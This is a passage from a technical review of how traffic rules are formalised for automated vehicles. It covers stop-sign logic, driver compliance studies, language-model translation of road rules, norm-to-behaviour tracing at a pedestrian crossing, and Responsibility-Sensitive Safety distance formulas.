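Suppose a car produces the following record, with invented figures.

| Time | Distance to the line | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.40 m | 1.00 m/s |
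| 1 s | 0.86 m | 0.08 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.80 m | 0.05 m/s |
| 3 s | 0.75 m | 0.05 m/s |
| 4 s | 0.68 m | 0.08 m/s |
| 5 s | 0.04 m | 1.20 m/s |
| 6 s | Past the line | 2.00 m/s |

The car crosses the line between the fifth and sixth seconds, so the program checks whether it stopped for three seconds beforehand. From 1 to 4 seconds, the car is less than a metre from the line and slower than 0.1 m/s. It therefore obeys the rule, although it never stands still and creeps forward 18 centimetres.

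The verdict depends on the threshold for "stopped". In earlier work on motorways, Maierhofer and other colleagues defined a standstill the same way, with a threshold of 0.01 m/s. The next table uses both of their thresholds and one in between. The score covers only the "stopped" condition because a distance is hard to compare with a speed.

| Threshold for "stopped" | Longest stop at the line | Verdict | Score |
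|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 3 s | Obeyed | 0.02 |
| 0.06 m/s | 1 s | Broken | −0.02 |
| 0.01 m/s | None | Broken | −0.07 |

A car that rolls over the line at a steady 2 m/s scores −1.90 with the loosest threshold and −1.99 with the strictest. Creeping therefore scores as a much smaller fault than rolling through, whichever threshold engineers choose. Both papers include the threshold to allow for measurement error, since a sensor may report a slight movement when a car is standing still, but the threshold alone also decides whether the creeping car broke the law.

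A stop sign also requires the car to give way, so the rule needs a definition of "clear to go". Maierhofer and colleagues define it through the *conflict area*, where the paths of two vehicles cross. A car may be in this area only if no vehicle with priority will get there within the next second. It must also not make such a vehicle brake, which is defined as the vehicle being up to 15 metres behind and slowing by at least 1 m/s². If the vehicle with priority is already in the conflict area, the car may not enter within the next half-second.

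This definition refers to the future. With a recorded drive, the program can look up where the other vehicle was a second later, but a car waiting at the line has to predict where that vehicle will be.

*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program can check a planned drive against a rule. In the example, a car travelling at 5 m/s is about to enter either the left or the right lane, and the rule requires it to stay at least two seconds from a collision. The vehicle ahead in the left lane is also travelling at 5 m/s, so the car would never catch up with it. The vehicle in the right lane is about 5.5 metres ahead and travelling at 2 m/s, so the car would hit it in about 1.8 seconds. The program therefore accepts the left lane and rejects the right. These verdicts hold only if the other vehicles keep their current acceleration and make no optional manoeuvres, as the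 program assumes.

### From a treaty to German junctions

Rizaldi and Althoff (2015), in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, formalised five rules for motorways from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws. They wanted to settle who is responsible for a collision, and argued that a vehicle could not be held responsible if engineers could prove that it always obeyed the traffic rules.

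Even a short rule required many definitions. The treaty requires drivers to keep to the rightmost lane if possible, except when overtaking, but a recording contains only positions and speeds and does not label overtaking. Rizaldi and Althoff therefore defined overtaking as starting when a car touches the lane divider with another vehicle ahead, and ending when the car is completely back in its original lane with that vehicle behind.

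Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, divided the formalisation of traffic law into two tasks. *Codification* means turning the structure of a sentence into logic, and *concretisation* means deciding what its words mean on the road. They found concretisation harder. German law says that a driver who pulls out to overtake must not "endanger" anyone behind, must return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible", and must not "obstruct" the vehicle being overtaken. The team, which included legal scholars, consulted court decisions and commentaries to interpret these terms. Under their interpretation, for example, a following driver may have to slow down a little, as long as they can do so safely.

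The resulting formulas define both "endangered" and "obstructed" as a failure to keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind, so the two legal terms have the same meaning in the logic. They define "as soon as possible" as the exact moment when the gap is large enough. Under a literal reading, a driver who waits half a second longer has broken the rule.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned the procedure into four steps:

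1. Extract the rules from statutes, court decisions and advice from lawyers.
2. Restate each rule precisely in ordinary language, including when it applies.
3. Define the predicates.
4. Combine the predicates into a formula.

The second step gives lawyers a text they can check without reading logic.

Cities have received less attention than motorways, where there are no pedestrians or oncoming traffic. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), no comprehensive formalised set of traffic rules existed at the time. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) mentions only one earlier work on junctions in its comparison. The new logic in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) still focuses mainly on highway driving.

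The 2022 junction rules fill part of this gap. They cover stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. They leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and signals from police officers, and assume the vehicle has a clear view of the junction.

### How many human drivers comply

Both Maierhofer papers tested their formulas on recordings of human drivers in Germany. The motorway study covered more than 2,500 vehicles, each recorded for several seconds.

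| Motorway rule | Share of vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from vehicles ahead | 63% |
| Obey speed limits | 78% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 95% |
| Do not pass faster than traffic on the left, with exceptions | 99% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| All the rules tested | 37% |

No vehicle broke three other rules, on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, but only because the situations they cover never arose. The failure rates for the individual rules add up to about 65%, and 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule within a few seconds of filming, so very few broke more than one.

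At two junctions with traffic signs, almost all vehicles satisfied the priority and left-turn rules, and about 90% satisfied the stop-sign rule. The 90% figure overstates compliance among drivers who met a stop sign, because a formula of the form "if a vehicle crosses the line at a stop sign, then …" is automatically true for a vehicle that never meets one, and most of the recorded vehicles did not. If a quarter of the vehicles had met a stop sign (an invented share), a 10% failure rate overall would mean that 40% of those drivers broke the rule. Some of the drivers who broke it rolled through at low speed, and others stopped on the line or just past it.

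The recordings cannot show whether drivers broke the law so often or the formulas are stricter than the law. For instance, the safe-distance rule depends on assumptions about braking and reaction times, and different assumptions would change the 63%. Either way, a vehicle that obeyed every formula would drive differently from most of the traffic around it. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that strict compliance need not hold up traffic, because automated vehicles react faster than people do.

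### Vague words and missing exceptions

Legislators often leave terms vague on purpose, which is a reason to doubt that a precise formula can represent the law. Maierhofer and colleagues argue in response that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. They think precise rules make sense for automated vehicles because these vehicles record the scene around them.

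The reply works for some rules. Witnesses cannot tell a court whether a car was moving at 0.05 m/s, but a recording can come close. Limited evidence is only one reason for vague rules, however. Terms such as "due care" also let one rule cover situations that call for different behaviour, such as a lower speed beside a playground than on an empty street. Better recordings do not reduce the number of those situations.

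Exceptions cause a related difficulty. Formalisers can write down known exceptions, as Rizaldi and Althoff did with a rule that exempts priority vehicles from all other rules except the duty to avoid damage. But Manas (2023) observes that researchers in automated driving have yet to give serious attention to exceptions in emergencies.

The 2022 formula for traffic lights forbids a vehicle to cross on red, and the set of rules it belongs to excludes police signals. A monitor using the formula would therefore report a violation when a car follows a police officer's directions through a red light. The paper states this exclusion, but an engineer who receives only the formula cannot see that an exception is missing.

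Adding exceptions one at a time becomes laborious, because each may interact with the others. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes translating rules into *timed automata*, which are diagrams of states and permitted transitions with clocks attached, and running several together to find rules that may conflict. Halder and colleagues consider listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance to be often intractable, so they rank the rules and let the vehicle resolve conflicts as it drives. In one of their examples, the automated vehicle leaves its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle because making progress ranks above staying in the lane.

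### Hidden assumptions and the legal dispute

Salem and colleagues object to translating the law directly into formulas. The translation requires assumptions, some of them numerical, that depend heavily on the scenario. Readers can no longer trace these assumptions once they are in the formula. This is a problem for developers because ISO 21448 requires their specification to be traceable.

The stop-sign rule partly supports this objection. Maierhofer and colleagues are more open than the objection suggests, since they cite the sections of German law that support the rule as a whole and print a table of all the numerical values. But they label the values "user-defined" and do not explain why a driver must wait three seconds rather than two. A developer in another city could not tell whether the number came from a court, a lawyer or a guess. Recording the reason for each value would address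 much of the objection while keeping the logic.

Some lawyers have a deeper objection to direct translation. Salem and colleagues say its validity is open to question from a legal perspective, and cite two German works. One is an article whose title asks whether automated vehicles may break the law. The other is a book on the limits of applying law automatically by Hans Steege, a co-author of Salem's paper.

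Researchers formalising traffic law have made some concessions to lawyers. Legal scholars co-wrote the 2017 overtaking paper, and lawyers gave feedback on the junction rules. Rizaldi and Althoff also describe a fairly modest goal of deriving a specification for vehicles from legal texts. They therefore decided against *deontic logic*, a logic of permission and obligation that they consider better suited to drawing legal conclusions from facts. They present their work as a first step that needs further discussion before it could become a standard.

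The legal objection matters less when a developer uses the formula as an engineering requirement, which can differ slightly from the law. Requiring a car to stand still for three seconds, for example, is harmless in most places, whether or not a court would insist on it. The objection matters more for Rizaldi and Althoff's original aim, which was to clear manufacturers of responsibility. For that, a court has to accept that obeying the formula amounts to obeying the law, and a proof that the car satisfies the formula cannot establish this.

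It is also unclear who can check the translation. Halder and colleagues mention user studies that cast doubt on how easily people can interpret formulas in signal temporal logic. They respond that, in practice, experts write the formulas or software derives them from data. This is reasonable for engineers, but a judge or city official may be able to assess only the ordinary-language version, which makes that version more important.

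### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using large language models to write them. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules about a single German road marking, the solid white line. The rules came from court decisions and cover matters such as whether a load may stick out over the line and whether a driver may cross it to park. The model had to translate them into Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of logical rules.

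They compared three methods and judged each translation by hand.

| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| Rules reworded in a restricted form of English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Rules in their original wording, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Original wording, with instructions to reason in four stages | 15 of 20 (75%) |

In the four-stage method, the model first identifies who must do what and under which conditions, then describes the road scene the rule assumes, and finally writes the logic and an explanation. The sample is too small to give a precise error rate. With 15 correct out of 20, the true accuracy on similar rules could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones may well do better.

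Some of the errors were slips that a stronger model might avoid. One method turned "straight ahead or turning left" into "straight ahead and turning left". All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because they did not connect the narrow lane to the ban. Other errors came from the choice of language. Prolog has no built-in temporal operators, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban. Translating into temporal logic should help.

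Vague terms would remain a problem even with a better model. GPT-4.1 often translated "safe distance" into a predicate of the same name and left it undefined. Zin and colleagues accept that this is faithful to the law but limits what a vehicle can do with the translation. They conclude that a model cannot set thresholds for such terms without outside data or policy decisions, and that experts must still check the translations. For example, one of their 20 rules allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases", and a translation can reproduce that wording exactly without specifying whether a broken-down van is an exceptional case.

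Language models can considerably speed up the last of the motorway paper's four steps and help to draft the middle two. According to Zin and colleagues, earlier systems relied on people to resolve ambiguities and add context before translation, so the four-stage method also automates part of the second step. But someone still has to decide how long a stop must last and how slow counts as stopped. A newer model could readily suggest three seconds and 0.1 m/s. If developers accepted these numbers without asking for reasons, they would arrive sooner at the hidden assumptions that Salem and colleagues warn about.

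The four-stage method offers some protection because the model has to write down the background facts it relies on. For a rule about overtaking, one was that a solid white line separates opposing traffic. That is true on the road the rule describes, but other rules in the same set concern solid lines between lanes going the same way or along the edge of the road. A lawyer reading the list could quickly spot the mistake before anyone reused the statement for another rule.

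## Tracing specified behaviour back to legal and social expectations

Formulas can hide the assumptions behind them, so Salem and colleagues propose *Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis*, a method for writing those assumptions down. Developers start from what people expect of a vehicle and derive a requirement for a particular scenario, recording how they interpreted each expectation. If the vehicle later behaves badly, they can use the record to find the decision that caused it.

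### From norm behaviour to target behaviour

*Norm behaviour* is the behaviour expected of a vehicle in general under legal, social and ethical norms. These expectations may conflict. *Target behaviour* is what the vehicle shall do in one scenario, after developers have reconciled the expectations that apply there.

*Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber et al., 2022), which presents an earlier version of the method, illustrates the difference with a solid white line. The norm is that vehicles do not cross it. If something blocks the vehicle's lane and the next lane is free, developers might allow the vehicle to cross and justify this by the German legal provision on necessity. A court or an ethics council may later have to judge that justification, so the developers need to record their reasons.

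The method has four main steps:

1. Choose sources of expectations, such as the traffic code, and interpret them with the help of court decisions and legal commentaries.
2. Describe the relevant things on the road, and the relations between them, in a formal vocabulary.
3. Write rules that lead from facts about a scene to the manoeuvres the vehicle may perform.
4. Let a program check the rules for contradictions, and ask experts whether the resulting behaviour is right.

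If the last step reveals an error, developers go back to the rules, the vocabulary or the sources, depending on where the error lies. The analysis usually begins with documents, so it can easily miss unwritten expectations, which are a large part of intended behaviour.

### A legal opinion on a pedestrian crossing

Salem and colleagues try the method on a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing in a German town. In scenario A, a pedestrian is about to walk onto the crossing. In scenario B, the pedestrian is about to cross the road between the vehicle and the crossing. The team takes expectations only from Section 26 of the German road traffic regulations and its administrative guideline, which they interpret by following the four stages of a German legal opinion.

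| Stage | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Ask the question | Which duties does Section 26 place on the driver? |
| Definition | Set out the law and the facts it depends on | Drivers must let people cross who foreseeably intend to use a crossing. Stripes on the road mark a crossing, and a blue sign indicates it. |
| Subsumption | Apply the law to the case | The stripes and the sign are present. The pedestrian is near the crossing, which the team takes as a sign of wanting to cross. |
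| Result | Answer the question | Approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary. |

Lawyers would usually ask a yes-or-no question in the premise, but the team asked an open question to find out which facts matter.

Section 26 does not explain how a driver can tell that somebody intends to cross. The team therefore had to assume that a pedestrian near the crossing wants to use it. They recorded this assumption and warned that a larger study would probably have to revisit it.

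### How the rules produce a collision

In computer science, an *ontology* is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. For example, an ontology may contain a vehicle, a lane and a road, along with the facts that the vehicle is in the lane and the lane is part of the road. A program can conclude from these facts that the vehicle is on the road only if someone has supplied a rule for that conclusion.

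Salem and colleagues use two ontologies. One describes the surroundings, such as lanes, signs and road users. The other connects these to facts, manoeuvres and the legal source behind them. It locates everything on a grid of 12 zones around the vehicle. Four of the rules are, in plain words:

1. If the stripes are in the second zone ahead, the vehicle has registered them.
2. If the vehicle has registered the stripes and the blue sign, and is near the crossing, then there is a valid crossing.
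3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If a pedestrian intends to cross, the vehicle keeps its lane and stops.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario B after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid crossing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian near the crossing | Yes | Not inferred | No longer required |
| Pedestrian intends to cross | Yes | Not inferred | Yes |
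| Manoeuvre | Stop | Keep driving | Stop |

In scenario B, the pedestrian stands in a different zone, so the program does not infer that they are near the crossing. Rule 3 then does not apply, so the specified manoeuvre is to keep driving at the desired speed, and the vehicle hits the pedestrian.

The rules do not contradict one another in either scenario, so the consistency check could not reveal the fault. It was found because the specified behaviour was plainly wrong and disagreed with the legal opinion, which requires the driver to stop if necessary in both scenarios. The fault could then be traced to a recorded assumption. The vehicle stops only for people who intend to cross, and the team had assumed that this intention depends on being near the crossing.

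The record also shows that the translation from legal text to rules mistakenly narrowed the meaning of "near". The legal opinion treats the pedestrian as near the crossing in both scenarios, while the zone grid does so only in scenario A. An engineer who received only the rules could not have noticed this.

To repair the specification, the team removed the condition about location, so a pedestrian's presence is now enough to infer an intention to cross. German court decisions partly support this, since they have in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross outside the markings. The vehicle now stops in scenario B, but it also stops for anyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, including people waiting for a bus. Salem and colleagues suggest that later versions should take the pedestrian's posture into account.

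Another weakness is that the rules describe a single scene and cannot express time. Under the repaired rules, the vehicle would wait as long as the person stayed at the bus stop. Waymo's trouble with school buses seems to have been largely about when a stopped vehicle may move again, which the crossing example hardly addresses. Salem and colleagues mention temporal logic as a possible addition.

### Unknown is not the same as false

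Salem and colleagues use languages that make the *open-world assumption*, under which anything not stated is unknown. If a scene description includes no pedestrian, the program therefore cannot infer that the road is clear. A railway timetable is read under the *closed-world assumption* instead, so if it lists no train at 10:15, there is none.

Salem and colleagues think this suits an open environment. But the vehicle has to do something even when a relevant fact is unknown. The four rules above can lead only to a stop, so "keep driving" has to come from a further rule or a default. In scenario B, the vehicle in effect kept driving because it had found no reason to stop. Developers could have chosen a more careful default, such as slowing down until the vehicle can rule out that the pedestrian wants to cross, but this would make trips slower.

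If the program infers no manoeuvre for a scene, the specification is probably missing a rule. Scenario B would not have triggered this warning, because the specification did supply a manoeuvre, but the wrong one.

### How much the example proves

The 2022 version of the method used a different pair of scenarios. In the first, the vehicle had a clear view of the pavement leading to the crossing, while in the second a parked car hid part of that pavement. The team wrote its rules for the first scenario and then tried them on the second. Neither the ontology nor the rules contained the concept of a hidden area. Salem, Haber and colleagues report that experts had to discover this omission themselves, because the automatic check finds only logical errors.

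This fault differs from the one in scenario B. The team had written down that a person standing at the crossing wants to cross, but not that the vehicle could see that person. The method makes it easier to find faults in recorded assumptions, but it helps less with assumptions nobody noticed, because someone still has to think of a scenario that reveals them.

The evidence for the method is thin. It consists mainly of these small examples, all based on one legal provision, and the same people wrote the rules and chose the scenarios that broke them. Salem and colleagues argue that the fault in scenario B would have been harder to identify with another group's approach, which links requirements to features of the vehicle. This is plausible, but they did not have a second team test it on the same task. They judge that the method meets five of the nine requirements they set for it. They did not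 test whether a specification can adapt to changing expectations, for instance, and they left the link to the vehicle's necessary capabilities for later work.

The examples also leave out the hardest part of specifying target behaviour, which is reconciling conflicting expectations, because Section 26 on its own produced no conflict. A better test would include passengers who do not want to stop for everyone on the pavement, or local habits that differ from the law. Salem and colleagues name court cases and the recommendations of Germany's ethics committee as further sources. Until someone uses such sources, the method will have traced behaviour back only to legal expectations, not social ones.

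### The cost of covering a city

Developers currently describe each scenario by hand. To use invented figures, if a lawyer and an engineer needed one working day per scenario, a catalogue of 1,000 scenarios would take them both about four and a half years. Sharing an analysis between similar scenarios would reduce the work considerably, but it is unclear how far a finding from one scenario applies to the rest of the operational design domain. Salem and colleagues give no figures for the effort involved and say that someone would have to study it in a real development project.

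Automation currently saves less work than one might expect. The program cannot detect that a developer has put the pedestrian in the wrong zone. It also derives every consequence of the rules, including redundant statements that a developer then has to identify.

The method relies on lawyers to interpret the sources, systems engineers to turn the results into technical requirements, and someone to maintain the ontologies. To help the lawyers, the team drew the rules as a graph in which arrows lead from facts such as "valid crossing" to the manoeuvre. The team's impression, which did not come from a user study, was that lawyers could use the graph both to understand the specification and to suggest missing facts. This partly answers the worry that only specialists can check a formal specification.

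Language models could do some of the drafting, but they may make it harder to keep the vocabulary consistent. When Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate traffic rules, they gave it 60 ready-made predicates and allowed it to add others. They left how to review the additions for later. If one rule refers to a pedestrian "near the crossing" and another to a pedestrian "at the crossing", a program will not connect the two unless someone has stated how they are related.

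Recorded assumptions can also be useful after launch. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that a manufacturer's safety argument must address how valid its assumptions remain on the road. For the crossing, a fleet could count the people who cross before reaching the markings and those who stand nearby without crossing. Either count could show that the assumption about intention needs to change.

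The record may also matter in court. In Germany, a manufacturer can be liable for a design that falls short of the safety people can justifiably expect. A written reason could help the manufacturer show that it made a decision carefully, but it could also be evidence that the manufacturer knew an assumption was weak and kept it. Salem and colleagues claim only that their method leaves assumptions open to challenge, not that it guarantees compliance with the law.

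### Structured language for road rules

An easier option is to rewrite traffic rules in a restricted form of English. *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, a University of Warwick paper by Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, uses the pattern "IF a condition holds, you MUST do something, UNLESS an exception applies". The conditions can concern the surroundings, the vehicle's behaviour or a property such as visibility. The team plans to add a second level in formal logic and translate automatically between the two.

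One example comes from the Vienna Convention, which forbids drivers from overtaking a vehicle that is approaching a pedestrian crossing, or has stopped just before one, unless they are going slowly enough to stop immediately. The structured version of this rule is easy to read and stays close to the treaty.

The language allows imprecise statements. "Distance to junction is sufficient" and "distance to junction is greater than 10m" are both valid, but only the second can be verified without more data. The overtaking rule also contains an imprecise phrase, "sufficiently slow". An instruction that begins "be aware that" can never be verified, because nobody can measure a system's awareness.

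Rewriting can also change a rule's meaning. The UK Highway Code forbids drivers from using fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced. In the structured version, the ban applies only if fog is present, so it does not cover a clear night. The structured version also requires fog lights in thick fog, while the original rule only permits them. A reader can spot both changes by comparing the two short texts, which would be much harder if the structured version were a formula.

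Similarly, where the Highway Code says drivers *should* check that the road is clear before overtaking, the structured version says they MUST. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps: Logical English, Prolog, and Multi-agent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that "must" in the Code refers to legal duties, while "should" mostly describes good driving. They translate the Code's junction rules into another restricted form of English, meant for both people and vehicles. Advice such as "take extra care" may need extra rules to supply the common sense a human reader already has.

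The Warwick language keeps the link between a requirement and the traffic rule it came from, but it has no place to record the reasons behind an interpretation. A writer could produce "IF Pedestrian is near Crossing you MUST: Stop" and repeat the fault in scenario B, without recording what "near" was supposed to indicate. The language could still serve as an intermediate stage in the method of Salem and colleagues, who agree that tracing concepts to their sources helps.

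### A common vocabulary for behaviour

Companies and regulators also need to mean the same thing when they name a behaviour. *Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications* (BSI Flex 1891, 2025), a specification from the British standards body BSI, sorts the behaviour of automated vehicles and other road users into signalling, positioning and manoeuvres. It also provides a format for describing a vehicle's *behavioural competencies*, which cover the same three aspects plus awareness of the situation. The specification applies to driving automation Levels 3 to 5.

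BSI offers the document for free and invited comments on the first version until 31 July 2025, with a second version to follow. *Exploring the potential of standardized behaviour competencies in automated driving systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner et al., 2025) assesses what the industry could gain from harmonising such competencies. Its co-authors include Salem and Nolte from Braunschweig and Siddartha Khastgir from the Warwick team, so the two groups evidently see some common ground.

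A developer could use the BSI taxonomy to describe how the pedestrian crosses and the vehicle stops in terms a test house would understand. The taxonomy does not cover how to select behaviours for a scenario, how to test the vehicle's response to them, or remote operation. The developer would still have to decide how far from the stripes a person can stand before the vehicle no longer needs to stop.

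## Safe distances and reasonable assumptions about other road users

Whether a vehicle should stop for a person near a crossing depends partly on how fast both could move. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) expresses such judgements as distances. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a driving technology company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS specifies when a situation is dangerous and how each road user must then respond. Other software handles the rest of the driving, such as choosing a lane.

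Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They estimated that human drivers have a fatal accident about once per million hours of driving, and thought people would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate that, a test fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever a developer changed the planning software.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to produce a vehicle that never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. It cannot guarantee that the vehicle will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop other vehicles from driving into it. This approach follows the *duty of care* in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. Drivers cannot allow for the worst that everyone else might do, so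 they make assumptions about what others will reasonably do, and RSS expresses these assumptions as numbers.

### Five rules and a proof

RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

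Two cars are in a *dangerous situation* when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side in separate lanes have no lengthwise gap, but they are safe while the sideways gap is large enough. The *proper response* depends on which gap became too small last. If a car closes in on the one ahead, it must brake. If two neighbouring cars drift towards each other, both must stop drifting.

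The proof starts from a safe situation, in which there is by definition still room to respond. If the situation becomes dangerous, the proper response prevents a collision until the situation is safe again or the cars have stopped. Repeating this argument covers the whole trip. A car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and follow the strictest, because the responses never contradict one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no collisions occur if all road users respond properly and stay within the assumed limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the longitudinal part of the proof with KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and extends the result to computer code.

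According to Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model*, a self-driving car using RSS "will never cause an accident". This is partly a matter of definition. Under RSS, road users are responsible for a crash only if they failed to respond properly, but a court might define the cause differently.

### The minimum following distance

In the worst case RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at the assumed maximum rate. The rear car is accelerating at that moment, takes some time to respond, and then brakes only at the minimum required rate.

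| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 14 m/s |
| t | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car while it responds | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | Gentlest braking of the rear car after that | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

During the response time, the rear car travels v_r·t + a·t²/2, or 7.4 metres, and speeds up to 15.5 m/s. It then needs (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min), or 30.0 metres, to stop. The front car stops after v_f²/(2·b_max), or 12.25 metres. The rear car must have at least the difference as a gap:

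d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

This gives about 25.2 metres. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 15.1 m |
| The front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 27.6 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 37.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 39.4 m |

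Raising b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the gap by ten metres, from 1.8 seconds of driving to 1.1. The only change is a decision that the rear car can be relied on to brake harder. Likewise, b_max reflects a decision about how abruptly other people may reasonably brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that cautious values make the guarantee hold more often but the driving more defensive, and they want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving a social one, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

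The formula can also give too short a distance because it compares only where the cars come to rest. That comparison is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear one, as the original proof assumes. But Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a rear car with better brakes could hit the front car while both are still slowing down. If the two braking values in the example are swapped, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. The rear car would need at least 2.4 metres or so, because it would gain that much on the front car before their speeds matched. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula for such cases.

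### Junctions and pedestrians

Where two routes cross, the situation is safe as long as the vehicle without priority can still stop before entering the other route. With the original values, a car approaching from a side road at 8 m/s needs 15.7 metres to respond and stop. A driver on the main road has no reason to slow down while that car is at least 15.7 metres from the junction.

The third rule limits priority. For example, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, if there is room. However, RSS takes the order of priority as given, so developers would have to specify separately that the police officer who waves a car through a red light changes who has priority.

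Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set separate values for pedestrians. They consider a person standing on a residential street who could set off in any direction. They assume that this person accelerates at up to 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate to a stop, covering 50 centimetres in total. The vehicle must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around the person. The circle is small because they assume the pedestrian will notice the danger and stop, which a small child may not do. For a person running at 10 km/h, the same calculation gives about 5 metres, although the paper states 15 metres.

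On other roads, vehicles have priority, and a driver may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. The vehicle must still brake if somebody steps out far enough ahead, but under RSS the vehicle is not responsible if they step out too close for it to stop. The pedestrian in Tempe was far enough ahead, but RSS could have helped her only if Uber's software had kept track of where she was going.

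### How fast someone may step out

Applying RSS to the hidden pedestrian in Nolte and colleagues' hazard analysis also requires an assumption about the pedestrian's speed. A vehicle must allow for a road user in every hidden place, moving at any reasonable speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not give a top speed for a person stepping out from behind a parked car, so developers have to set one.

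A simplified example shows how a car's maximum safe speed depends on the assumed speed of pedestrians. Suppose a car passes two metres from a row of parked cars, responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². To be cautious, its developers require it to be stationary by the time anyone who emerges has covered those two metres. A person moving at speed s takes 2/s seconds, and a car travelling at speed v takes 0.5 + v/6 seconds to stop, so v can be at most 6 × (2/s − 0.5). The pedestrian speeds in the table come from studies listed by the engineering association IEEE (2022).

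| Assumed pedestrian | Speed | Highest speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Average walker at a crossing | 1.5 m/s | 18 km/h |
| Fastest walker in a laboratory study | 1.8 m/s | 13 km/h |
| Jogger at average peak speed | 2.5 m/s | 6 km/h |
| Fastest jogger in a laboratory study | 4.0 m/s | 0 km/h |

The requirement is stricter than necessary, since a car almost level with the person may get past in time. Even so, a car that allowed for a jogger behind every parked vehicle would hardly move. IEEE's list also includes a runner at 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of a world-record sprinter.

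Koopman and colleagues suggest varying the assumption with the context. A child is unlikely to run into the road in the middle of the night, but more likely to when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the vehicle should slow to a crawl on the assumption that a child will follow. Good drivers do much the same, but for an automated vehicle, developers have to specify each clue and how much it should count.

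### What IEEE 2846 fixes and leaves open

The standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) lists the assumptions developers must make about other road users. It covers behaviour that is *reasonably foreseeable*, which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of a set of common scenarios, the standard identifies the movements that need a limit.

| Scenario | Examples of what developers must limit |
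|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | How hard they may brake |
| Driving beside another road user | How fast they may move or accelerate sideways, and how long they take to respond |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing | How fast they may move and change direction, and how long they take to respond |

IEEE's overview of the draft sets no numerical limits, but it mentions a German rule that a vehicle may assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Under that assumption, the following vehicle in the RSS example would have to stay 27.6 metres behind the one ahead.

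Developers could therefore follow the standard and still choose very different distances. Salem and colleagues observe that it covers only a minimum set of assumptions about movement, which regulators or manufacturers have to refine. It also does not specify how these assumptions should depend on the operational design domain. According to the IEEE working group's page (*WG*), the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE has since published an amendment and guidance on finding and validating values (IEEE 3321, 2024).

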